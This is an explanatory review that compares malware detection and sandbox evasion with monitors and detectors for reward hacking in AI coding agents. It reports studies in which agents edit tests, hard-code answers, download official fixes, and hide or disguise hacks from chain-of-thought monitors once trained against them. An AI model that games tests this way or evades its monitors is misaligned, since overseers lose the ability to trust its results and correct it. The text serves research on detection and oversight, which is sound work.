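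Most malware authors reuse code. Microsoft counted 97,924 malware variants in one half-year in the mid-2000s, while a typical half-year produced only a few hundred families. The Sobig worm went through versions A to F, each a small change from the one before. A signature taken from code that a whole family shares can therefore catch many variants, including some the analyst has never seen. According to Christodorescu and Jha, certification laboratories required scanners to find every virus on a current list of those in circulation and at least 90% of those known only from collections.

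Signatures are also quick to distribute, because a new string goes out in a database update. A virus that needs its own detection program may require a new version of the scanner, which Ször and Ferrie warn could take weeks or months to reach every platform. Scanning speed matters too, because people stop using a slow scanner.

Finally, people can read a signature and judge whether it makes sense. Norton's signature for Yovp consisted of two lines from the code that spread the virus by floppy disk. An analyst can see why those lines are suspicious and predict some of the variants they will miss, which is much harder to do for a classifier with tens of thousands of features. A rule that points to the exact command it matched gives the same benefit to a team reviewing an agent's trajectories.

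### How much the history establishes

Virus writers went through this sequence more than once. DOS viruses were highly complex by 1996, but when Windows replaced DOS, virus writers had to learn a new system and start again with simple encryption. Within about five years, Windows viruses had gone through fixed sets of decryptors, random decryptors and metamorphic bodies. The second sequence was hardly independent of the first, because the techniques were already known and some of the same people were involved. The stages also overlapped. Whale, a DOS virus that chose from a few dozen decryptors, appeared in 1990, the same year as 1260, a virus with fully random decryptors.

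Antivirus researchers wrote most of this history, and they wrote about the viruses that gave them trouble, which were not necessarily the ones that spread. Many polymorphic viruses had bugs that kept them from ever circulating. In a notice reprinted in HITB's *Linux.Simile* (2002), Symantec called the fourth variant of Simile very complex but said that no customer had yet submitted a copy. Nobody in these accounts counted how many signatures failed or measured how long a typical one lasted before a new form evaded it.

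In the three measurement studies, researchers altered programs but left the detectors unchanged. The miss rates therefore measure how vulnerable a detector was to particular changes, not how often malware authors made them. Moser and colleagues said that nobody had yet encountered their technique in real malware.

The malware record makes it reasonable to expect that when people know about a detector and gain by escaping it, some of them will change the features it matches, and often only those. But malware writers did this on purpose, over months or years, and often knew how scanners worked. A developer can't use this history to estimate how often a detector would fail in a training run, where new forms of reward hacking turn up by chance.

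## The malware record: behavioural detection and its costs

Researchers had been observing programs as they run for about a decade when Moser and colleagues recommended it. A program can do damage only when it runs. To change a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. A virus that encrypts its victim's files may be able to rewrite its own code in millions of ways, but every version has to open those files and write to them.

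### Recording what is normal

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used system calls to detect intruders who take control of a legitimate program. They recorded the calls a program makes in ordinary use and treated departures from that record as suspicious, without describing any attack in advance. This approach is known as anomaly detection. Like the rule in the Python puzzle that accepts only whole numbers, it relies on a list of what is allowed, but the list comes from observation.

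The detector records pairs of calls, matching each call with those one, two and three places later. For example, suppose a normal run makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. A new run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". A run of eight calls contains 18 pairs at these distances, and four of the new run's pairs never occurred in the normal run, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

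The main test used sendmail, a Unix mail program. The researchers sent 112 messages designed to exercise its normal functions, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record of normal behaviour contained only about 1,500 entries. They then ran several attacks on sendmail and one on lpr, a printing program with its own record. The table gives the mismatch rates.

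| Event | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack that adds a message to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows a memory buffer, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an outdated mail alias | 0.3% |
| Attack on lpr | 1.4% |
| Two unsuccessful attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts that forward mail to each other | 1.8% |

The last event is a configuration mistake, yet it produced more mismatches than two of the four successful attacks. A threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also flag the mistake. The experiment doesn't give a false positive rate for ordinary mail, because whenever a normal test message produced a mismatch, the researchers added it to the record. A follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998), also used recordings of programs in live use.

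The record leaves out the details of each call, such as which file the program opens. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to catch an intruder who uses someone else's account, or one who seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it. In both cases, the monitored program makes its usual calls. Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* showed more generally that a sophisticated attacker can make an intrusion look normal to such a detector.

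Later researchers often matched whole sequences of calls instead of pairs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that the original pairs produced significantly fewer false positives but might be more vulnerable to mimicry. A detector with a looser definition of normal behaviour raises fewer false alarms but gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

### Running suspicious files in a sandbox

An unknown file has no record of normal behaviour, so a security company can run it in a sandbox, an isolated, often virtual, computer that logs network use and changes to files and settings. Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues (2018), in *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques*, describe this as judging a file by what it does rather than what it is. Packing and code mutation do little to hide malware from this method, because the program has to restore itself and act to do any harm.

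In 2005, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues proposed a compromise, a semantics-aware detector that looks for the effect of code without running it. An analyst writes a template for a suspicious act, such as decrypting a block of memory and then executing the result. The detector searches a program for any instructions with that effect. For several common kinds of disguise, this method provably catches every disguised copy. But Moser and colleagues defeated a similar detector with worms they had altered.

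Behavioural detection makes evasion harder because changing what malware does can defeat its purpose. A packer alters nearly every byte of a program but leaves it just as useful to a criminal. By contrast, a program that stops encrypting files to look harmless does no harm until it starts again. Its author therefore has to make it act only when it is not being monitored, or make the harmful act resemble a legitimate one. Both approaches require some knowledge of the detector and of the computers on which the program will run.

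Behavioural detection also requires more computing power from defenders. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) ran each file for five minutes on one of 150 virtual machines, so the cluster could process at most 43,200 files a day. Keeping up with the 680,000 files that VirusTotal was receiving each day would have taken about 16 such clusters. A signature scanner, by contrast, can check a file before anyone opens it.

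The delay also rules out a sandbox check each time someone opens a program. A behavioural detector on the user's computer avoids the delay, but it can observe malware only once the malware is running.

### Malware that recognises analysis

Afianian and colleagues divide sandbox evasion into two kinds. In the first, the malware looks for signs of an analysis system and behaves harmlessly if it finds them, as some AI models do when they recognise a test. In the second, the malware can evade analysis without needing to recognise the sandbox. It may wait, because a sandbox can spend only a limited time on each file, or act only after a particular trigger. They write that sandbox designers had concentrated on the first kind and that malware authors were gradually adopting the second.

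Early estimates of how common this is varied widely. Maffia and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 40% of malicious programs did less when observed, a 2009 study that found evasion aimed at one particular sandbox in 0.03% of samples, and a 2012 study that found checks for virtual machines in 81%. The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things, and Maffia and colleagues also blame small malware collections and unclear methods.

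Their own study covered 183,340 Windows programs, including 9,871 harmless ones. They built a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented evasion techniques and feeds the program false information when a check would reveal the analysis. Otherwise, malware might stop after its first successful check, and the researchers would not see the others.

Of the malware from 2016 that ran, 32.0% used at least one of these techniques. The share fell to 29.8% in 2018 and rose to 40.4% in 2020. In a separate collection with up to 100 samples from each malware family, it was 42.1%. For harmless software it was 8.4%, although about half of those programs failed to start, mostly because they lacked files from a full installation.

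A program can make one of these checks for an innocent reason, so the researchers ran a sample of 10,000 programs twice, once with the signs of analysis hidden and once with them visible. For the four most common checks, about 92% of programs behaved the same both times, and the researchers left these checks out of their totals. One of the four reads the position of the mouse cursor, which ordinary software uses to place menus. For three checks that look for a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, only 4% behaved the same both times. For two checks of disk space and memory, the figures were 33% and 26%.

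This second run makes the totals much more credible than a count of suspicious code would be. They are still too low if some malware used unpublished techniques, and they don't cover malware written after 2020. Most of the malware in the study used none of the 53 techniques, which suggests that many malware authors did not need them.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Evasion can also distort a detector's training data. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied classifiers that read traces, records of what a program does as it runs. On sandbox traces, three existing methods caught about 95% of malware with a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers then used around a million traces that a security company had collected from 26,000 programs on real computers. On these traces, classifiers trained in the sandbox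 caught about 17% of the malware at the same false positive rate. Training on traces from real computers raised this to about 49%.

Part of the fall comes from the choice of programs. Security products use signatures and other quick checks first and pass only the unresolved cases to a behavioural detector. The malware in the real-world data had already escaped the company's defences. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test a similar mix of difficult programs, recall fell from 95% to about 60%, although nobody had altered a program to fool the classifiers. The earlier checks had removed the easy cases, so recall measured on a general collection overstated what the last detector in the chain would catch.

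The sandbox itself explains much of the rest. Related programs produced very similar traces in the sandbox, while the same program could behave quite differently on two real computers. Malware that recognised the sandbox and stopped early left a very short trace, so the classifiers learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware. That sign disappeared on real computers, where the malware did not stop early. Evasion had therefore inflated the classifiers' laboratory results. Techniques meant to correct these problems raised recall only from 17% to 22% for classifiers trained on sandbox traces, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on traces from real computers.

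### Acts that are harmful only in context

Even a complete and accurate trace of a program's behaviour may not show whether the program is malicious. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026), an article on what malware analysis can teach evaluators of AI agents, gives three examples. A program that schedules a task may be automating routine work or ensuring that it survives a restart. One that writes files may be saving temporary data or encrypting documents for ransom. One that uploads data to a cloud folder may be backing it up or stealing it.

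A harmless program and a malicious one can make identical system calls, just as a coding agent can run the same command to list a repository's history for honest work or to find the answer. To distinguish them, a detector has to use other information, such as which files the program opened, where the data went or whether the user asked for it. A backup program and a data-stealing program may both read every document on a disk, but they differ in who controls the destination. If the detector has no information about who controls the destination, its designer has to choose between missed thefts and false alarms. For example, flagging all large uploads catches the data-stealing program but also produces false alarms for people who make backups.

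Behavioural detection has only a limited advantage over signatures. A rule about a program's effects still works when the code is rewritten, but only if those effects distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. The rule in the Python puzzle works because an ordinary number never equals several different values. But most actions of a general-purpose program can be either harmful or harmless, so rules about them raise false alarms, which become a serious problem when real attacks are rare.

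### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) derives the size of this problem from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful. Let r be the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Harmful cases that the detector flags make up a share pr of the total. Harmless cases make up 1 − p, and the detector flags a share f of those. So

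precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 1% of programs are malicious and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 are malicious and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless programs, which is 495. Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, so precision is about 15%.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 malicious programs would have a precision of 17%. Reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, with recall at 90%, would raise precision to 48%. The next table shows precision for other combinations at the same recall.

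| Prevalence | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

In Axelsson's own, more extreme example, a small computer installation produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each, so p is 0.00002. A detector with perfect recall would have a precision of 66% if it raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless cases, and about 2% if it raised one per 1,000. Axelsson estimated that several of the systems tested at the time had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for this setting. The anomaly detectors did worst, while the best signature detector came close to the requirement.

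Axelsson acknowledges that the intrusion rate in this example is an assumption. The share of false alarms that a human operator will tolerate is also an assumption. No one had measured it for computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who supervise power stations and factories. These suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

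Suppose 1% of the programs reaching Kaya and colleagues' classifiers were malicious. At a 1% false positive rate, the formula would give a precision of 49% for their 95% recall in the sandbox and 15% for their 17% recall on real computers. Precision would fall because the operator would see fewer real detections among roughly the same number of false alarms.

For coding agents, prevalence depends heavily on the setting. Zhang found severe evasion of oversight in 2% of real sessions. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of only 27%. If an agent cheats in 60% of its runs, as some models have in tests, the same detector's precision would be 96%. Precision measured on a dataset where hacks are common therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use.

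Low precision is most harmful when a person has to investigate each flag. It matters less for the incentives a training penalty creates, because whether hacking earns more reward than honest work does not depend on how common hacking is. A detector whose alarms are mostly false could still deter hacking if it is much more likely to flag a hack than an honest attempt.

### What evasion cost, and where it went

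As detectors moved from examining code to examining behaviour, malware authors changed how they evaded detection. They first altered the appearance of their programs, then began to target the conditions under which the programs were analysed, according to Aonzo and colleagues, who draw on Afianian and colleagues and on a 2012 survey by Egele and colleagues.

Virtual machine checks show that this second kind of evasion can have a drawback for attackers. In 2016 and 2017, the most common check of this type looked for an identifier typical of virtual machines. By 2020 it was no longer among the 20 most common techniques that Maffia and colleagues found. They suggest that companies had moved so many of their real servers onto virtual machines that malware that did not run on them would have missed valuable victims. Packing a file does not exclude victims in this way.

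But malware authors kept using evasion techniques when the drawbacks of one check became too great. Over the same five years, checks for debuggers became more common. Maffia and colleagues think this may be a response to the growing number of security professionals able to reverse-engineer malware.

Defenders are still working on ways to counter evasion. The system in *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) runs a sample in a sandbox, uses a language model to write rules that counter the sample's evasion checks, and runs the sample again. This exposed behaviour in known malware families that an ordinary sandbox run had not revealed.

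## Accuracy of reward-hack detectors before any model is trained against them

A syntactic detector can do well when honest code never needs the constructs the detector forbids. One research team gave about 80 open-weight language models ten attempts at each of 250 hard Python puzzles of the kind described earlier. One model that scored unusually well was often tricking the programs that checked its answers, so the team wrote a detector to remove the hacks from the scores.

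The detector is about 300 lines long. It parses each submission and flags any that imports one of four modules, which have no honest use in these puzzles. It then looks for seven kinds of pattern:

- classes that redefine basic operations, such as equality or addition
- changes to the checking program
- changes to imported modules
- changes to Python's built-in functions
- changes to global variables
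- code or classes created at run time
- changes to an object's type or to Python's record of loaded modules

If a submission gives one of the protected parts a second name, the detector follows that name too.

Both forms of the hack in the earlier puzzle would set off this detector. Even the ban on creating classes at run time should cause very few false alarms here, because a legitimate solution only has to calculate a value and return it. The team found that legitimate solutions defined only one of Python's special methods, the one that sets up a new object, which the detector ignores.

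The detector made no errors on 70 hacks and 26 clean solutions. But the team had refined the rules on these same manually labelled examples, so the score shows how well the rules fit known cases. The team says the detector also generalises well to new data but gives no figures.

Even a perfect score on 96 new examples would leave room for large errors. A detector that misses a share m of hacks has a (1 − m)^70 chance of catching all of 70 randomly chosen ones, which is at least 5% for any m up to 4.2%. By the same calculation, a detector that flags none of the 26 clean solutions could still have a false positive rate of up to 10.9%. If 1% of submissions were hacks and a detector had both of those error rates, about 8% of the submissions it flagged would be hacks.

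The results for the 80 models limit false alarms much more tightly. The version of Phi-4 without reasoning had only five detected hacks in 2,500 attempts, so at most 0.2% of its submissions were false alarms. There is no comparable limit on missed hacks, which could affect the main finding that the reasoning version of a model hacked between 2.0 and 22.8 times as often as the version without reasoning. If reasoning models also hack in less familiar ways, the true difference is larger.

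### Rules applied to real repositories

Repairing a real repository requires many actions that a rule written for puzzles can forbid. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a small Microsoft Research coding agent that they trained on about 1,500 synthetic tasks and tested on real issues from Python projects. To find reward hacking, they searched the agent's commands, edits and final messages with a broad set of rules, then passed every match to three LLM judges, whose majority vote decided whether it was reward hacking. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories and the judges confirmed 31, giving the rules a precision of 5.7%.

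Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules over-inclusive because the judges would discard the false alarms. The rules spared the judges from reading the other 1,953 trajectories but could not serve as a penalty on their own. If the judges were right, the rules wrongly flagged 515 trajectories, or about 21% of the clean ones. Because only about 1% of trajectories contained confirmed hacks, the rules' precision would be 5.7% even if they caught every hack. Reaching 50% precision with the same 31 hacks would require a false positive rate of 1.3%.

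Many of the false alarms came from ordinary use of Git, which stores a repository's history as a series of saved changes called commits. As in Gui's study, an agent can use the same command honestly or to cheat. For example, an agent may display an old commit to learn how a bug arose, but the same command leaks the solution if the commit is newer than the version the agent started from and contains the fix.

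The judges are instructed to treat the commit's date as the strongest evidence. A rule could also look up the date, but it would then depend on what the command retrieved, not only on the command's form. Developers can also remove later commits from the repository, as Gui did, so that the command shows only earlier history.

Edits to tests are hard to classify for a similar reason. An agent that changes what a function does often has to update the function's tests, so the judges had to work out whether the official fix would pass the edited test. Kim and colleagues consider about five of the judgements on weakened tests to be borderline.

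The number of hacks is unclear. Thirty-one hacks in 2,499 trajectories is 1.24%, but Kim and colleagues also give attempt rates of 2.5% and 3.07% without explaining the difference. A rate of 3.07% would fit 46 hacks in 1,500 runs (three runs for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks). The total of 2,499 is close to one run per task for each of the model's five successive versions, but according to the appendix, the analysis covered only the last version. If the 3.07% rate applied to all 2,499 trajectories, there would be about 77 hacks and the precision would be 14%, which is still low.

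Kim and colleagues write that their infrastructure blocked every attempted hack. Most confirmed attempts weakened tests that the harness later overwrote, so they could not have affected the score. But in the paper's worked example, which they label an effective hack in the appendix, the agent downloaded the official fix from a public website, submitted the same change and received the full reward.

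### Hacks that no rule flagged

The recall of these rules is unknown because the judges never read the unflagged trajectories. Recall was 100% if those trajectories contained no hacks, 50% if they contained 31, and 10% if they contained 279. Precision is 5.7% in all three cases.

Reviewing a random sample of 200 of the 1,953 unflagged trajectories would narrow the range of possible recall. If reviewers found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that hacks made up less than about 1.5% of the unflagged trajectories, or 29 in total, which would put recall at about 50% or more.

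Accuracy also depends on whether a developer counts trajectories or commands. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 trajectories in which AI agents doing research cheated. The median trajectory has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of honest commands and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 93% of honest 264-command trajectories. To keep that share to 5%, the rule could wrongly flag only about one honest command in 5,000.

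### Test edits, held-out tests and LLM judges

*EvilGenie* compares three kinds of check on the same 154 programming problems. Nine problems have tests that are wrong or reject some valid answers. The table counts flags across OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, but the GPT-5 judge's row excludes Gemini CLI.

| Check | Submissions flagged | Reward hacks among them |
|---|---|---|
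| Edit to a test file | 6 | 1 |
| Passed visible tests, failed a held-out test | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 12 | 9 |

All six edits came from Gemini CLI. In five cases it deleted the test program after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it altered the test program, which the researchers counted as a hack, but its solution was correct. So none of the edits the check found had let a wrong solution pass. The check also could not detect the more common hack in these runs, writing the expected answers into the solution.

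Of the seven other submissions that failed a held-out test, three used heuristics that worked for many inputs but did not solve the problem, three were correct but too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones. Some hacks failed the visible tests because Claude Code had hard-coded only a few of the answers, so a developer who looks for hacks only among submissions that pass the visible tests would miss them.

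The GPT-5 judge raised three false alarms and missed two hacks. Four of these five errors were on the nine problems with faulty tests. The judge did not see the tests, so when a test expected a wrong answer and the agent hard-coded it, the submission looked like an honest mistake. The sample is very small, and finding nine out of 11 hacks is consistent with a recall anywhere between about 48% and 98%. The paper gives the number of hacks as 12, but its counts add up to 11. As with the repository rules, people reviewed the flagged submissions and only spot-checked the rest, so the true recall could be lower.

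Judging is harder on more complex tasks. *EvilGenie* cites METR's tests of GPT-5, in which the monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of runs without hacks. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs. At that prevalence, those error rates would give a precision of about 30%.

### Hacks that depend on context

If rules miss acts that are wrong only in context, an LLM judge might catch them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this on TRACE, a collection of 517 coding trajectories, of which 249 are honest. The hacks belong to 54 types. Some are syntactic, such as changing a test or targeting particular test cases. Others are semantic, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool, and a judge can recognise them only by understanding the situation.

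Judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at identifying the type of a syntactic hack, where 1 is perfect, and between 0 and 0.4 for semantic hacks. Deshpande and colleagues calculated these scores only for hacks that a judge had already detected, so the scores measure how well the judge explained a hack, not whether it noticed one. The scores still suggest that judges are weakest on the hacks that are hardest to write rules for.

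Detection was poor overall. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged across two classes, honest and hacked trajectories. On this mix of the two, a coin flip would score about 50% and a judge that never flagged anything about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the hacks. Judges often accepted a shortcut because the user in the trajectory had approved it or because the agent had described it openly.

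These were the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The trajectories are also synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, following instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers removed unconvincing ones. Because the results show how judges handle difficult cases, they can't be used to estimate how many hacks judges would miss in a typical training run.

### Attempts and successes

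Developers who train a monitor must decide whether a failed hack counts as a hack. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACKTRACE* that it should. They collected 173,561 trajectories in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked on programming problems, sometimes with permission to edit the tests. GPT-5.4 labelled attempts to cheat, such as tampering with a test or hard-coding an answer. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the submission passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

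The table shows how well several monitors recognised attempts to cheat, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a monitor scores a random cheating trajectory higher than a random honest one on the same problem. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Monitor | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the code's syntax tree | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| The same, plus 7 features of input and output values | 0.991 | 0.973 |
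| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| All 22 features plus activation probes | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its attempts to cheat involved editing them, and a comparison of syntax trees exposed the change. When it could not, the same syntax-tree features were no better than guessing, because the model had to cheat in its solution instead. Adding seven features based on the input and output values in the code restored most of the accuracy. A syntactic detector that looks almost perfect in one environment can therefore be useless in another, even with the same model and kind of task.

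The near-perfect scores for editable tests are partly circular, because GPT-5.4 was given the syntax-tree comparison when it assigned the labels. A human reviewer, assisted by a language model, agreed with 97% of a sample of 305 labels. High accuracy before training is weak evidence that a detector will stay accurate during training. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.953 across both environments but lost its accuracy when the researchers used it as a penalty.

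The evidence for labelling attempts, rather than only successes, comes mainly from the runs with editable tests. The training data for those runs contained 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 succeeded. A monitor trained to recognise successes was therefore given the other 10,709 attempts as examples of acceptable work. Six of the seven monitors trained this way scored attempts lower than honest work more often than not, with AUCs between 0.133 and 0.331. The seventh had an AUC of 0.650. When the researchers trained the same monitors to recognise attempts, the AUCs were between 0.946 and 0.998. With read-only tests, about 79% of attempts succeeded, so the two sets of labels were similar and the choice between them mattered much less.

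Monitors trained on labels for attempted hacks were usually worse at distinguishing successful hacks from everything else. The test was weak, though, because three problems supplied 80% of the successful hacks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) instead counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a failed submission has not exploited anything. This is sensible for measuring how much hacking inflates a score, but it suits training less well, because an attempted hack that fails today may succeed on an easier test or with a more capable model. *Countdown-Code* also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove hacking, which is consistent with the four honest submissions in *EvilGenie* that failed held-out tests.

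### A pattern and two graders

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, combined a syntactic detector with a behavioural check. They studied three known hacks: ending the test program early with a success status, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and adding a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes. A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

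1. The detector found one of the three patterns in the code.
2. The submission passed the ordinary grader, which all three hacks can fool.
3. It failed a strict grader, which runs the solution in a separate process and compares its output with the right answer as text.

None of these conditions is enough by itself. The pattern may be in code that never runs or may accompany a correct solution. A submission can also pass one grader and fail the other for an unrelated reason. When all three conditions hold, the hack is the most likely explanation for the pass.

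Hu and colleagues inspected 400 randomly chosen positives, and all were hacks. This result makes it unlikely that more than about 0.75% of positives are false for the two hacks the sample covered. The sample did not include the hack that uses an object that compares equal to everything.

The criterion is precise but has lower recall, because it leaves out every other type of hack and every failed attempt. It also misses solutions with hard-coded answers, which pass both graders because the strict one uses the same test inputs. Hu and colleagues found such solutions in two of their four trained models. The rates they report are therefore minimums.

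They used these labels to measure whether hacks spread between agents. They gave clean agents ten passing submissions from an agent that had learned to add the configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A hack that spreads by imitation tends to keep its form, so one signature can catch many copies, just as one signature could catch many members of a malware family.

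The text around the hack can still change. In some chains of Gemini agents, where each agent learned from the one before, comments justifying the hack became more common and more persuasive. An LLM judge reads these comments, which a parser ignores. Hu and colleagues also used language models to review submissions. These reviewers blocked most hacks but rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that a submission had passed the ordinary grader.

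### Prompted hacks and hacks learned in training

Researchers requested or inserted many of the hacks in these collections. They prompted Qwen3-8B to pass the tests by any means necessary. Of the 169 trajectories in *Aligning Autoresearch*, 128 contain hacks that the researchers inserted, because agents rarely hacked when told not to and used only a few methods when they did. A monitor that recognises these hacks may not recognise those a model learns in training.

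The four models that Hu and colleagues trained show how large the difference can be for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. In one set of runs, the system prompt described the three hacks. In another, the models had learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents, and the prompt did not mention hacking. Reinforcement learning then increased hacking in both sets. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged each confirmed hack, hid it or disguised it as something legitimate. The table gives the share of confirmed hacks that were hidden or disguised, and its figures for the first set of runs are from a neutrally worded prompt.

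| Model | Prompt described the hacks | Model had learned from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2% | about 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | about 30% |

A monitor that looked for admissions in the reasoning would have caught nearly all of Gemma's hacks in the first set of runs and hardly any in the second. For the larger Qwen model, it would have caught a larger share in the second set than in the first. A syntactic detector that reads only the submitted code would not be affected by these differences.

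The reward in this training depended only on the test result and the format of the reasoning, so nothing penalised a model for revealing a hack. If a model hides its reasoning after training against a monitor, the monitor therefore may not be the cause, and an experimenter needs a comparison run without the penalty.

The prompt's wording also mattered. When the prompt said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks, the smaller Qwen model disguised 61% of its hacks and hid another 37%. A typical disguise presented the hack as a safeguard against cheating. When asked factual questions about the same methods, however, the model still identified them as reward hacks.

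*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested monitors on hacks produced during reinforcement learning. The hacks came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from models that had first received character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of rules about its conduct. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest passing runs from before the reinforcement learning. On programming problems, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not see the models' reasoning, caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b but only 61% of those by the character-trained models.

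Most of that gap arose because the models hacked on different tasks. A monitor's recall can therefore change when a model starts hacking on different tasks, even if the model's methods stay the same. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the threshold for these problems is based on 187 honest runs, where a 2% rate amounts to about four false positives.

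## Experiments in which training against a monitor hid the behaviour

The detectors in the previous section were run on agents that had received no reward for evading them. When a developer subtracts a monitor's score from the reward, training can lower that score either by making the agent hack less or by making its hacks harder for the monitor to detect.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to monitor the written reasoning of coding agents, then added its verdict to the training reward as a penalty (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). Zhou and Tao write in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) that the experiment showed such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of hacking faster than it removes the hacking itself.

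Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is useful to a monitor partly because training usually ignores it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that training normally scores only the final result. A model therefore loses no reward by writing down a plan to cheat, and models often do so in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". The paper cites Baker and colleagues to support the view that monitors can catch misbehaviour more effectively when they read reasoning than when they see only actions. But if the monitor's verdict affects the reward, a model can lose reward by writing down such a plan.

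### An early gain that did not last

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a coding environment inspired by one from Baker and colleagues, and tracked hacking throughout training. Each task was a short Python problem with three tests. The agent saw two tests and earned its reward by passing them, so a program that stored the two expected answers scored as well as a real solution. The researchers used the third, hidden test to distinguish such programs from real solutions.

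They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a few examples of hacking so that it would try both routes. The monitor was the same kind of model. It read the problem and the agent's reasoning but not the code, and the agent received extra reward when the monitor judged its solution genuine.

Hacking fell over roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, and a developer who had stopped there would probably have reported a success. Hacking then rose again, and the monitor judged more and more of the hacks legitimate.

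The table shows the final results with and without the monitor's verdict in the reward, for this task and two others. In the mathematics task, a faulty checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the formalisation task, the agent had to translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem.

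| Task | Monitor in the reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacks | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | No | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Python | Yes | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Mathematics | No | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Formalisation | No | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Formalisation | Yes | 1% | 98% | 1% |

Accuracy depends heavily on how common hacks are. In the Python runs with the monitor in the reward, 72% of the final outputs were hacks, so the monitor's 28% accuracy was the same as it would have got by calling every output genuine. Recall, the share of hacks caught, gives a clearer comparison. The published figures imply that the monitor caught at least 92% of hacks by agents trained without it, but at most 40%, and possibly almost none, of hacks by agents trained against it.

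The penalty still helped on the Python problems, where genuine solutions rose from 3% to 25%. It barely changed hacking in mathematics, and in the formalisation task hacking ended higher with the monitor than without it. These are averages over three runs, or two for formalisation.

The monitor's accuracy was low in mathematics and formalisation even without a penalty on reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, similarly report that a monitor flagged only 18% of hacks by models trained without one. The penalty's effect on each task is the difference between that task's two rows.

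### A lower score and changed behaviour

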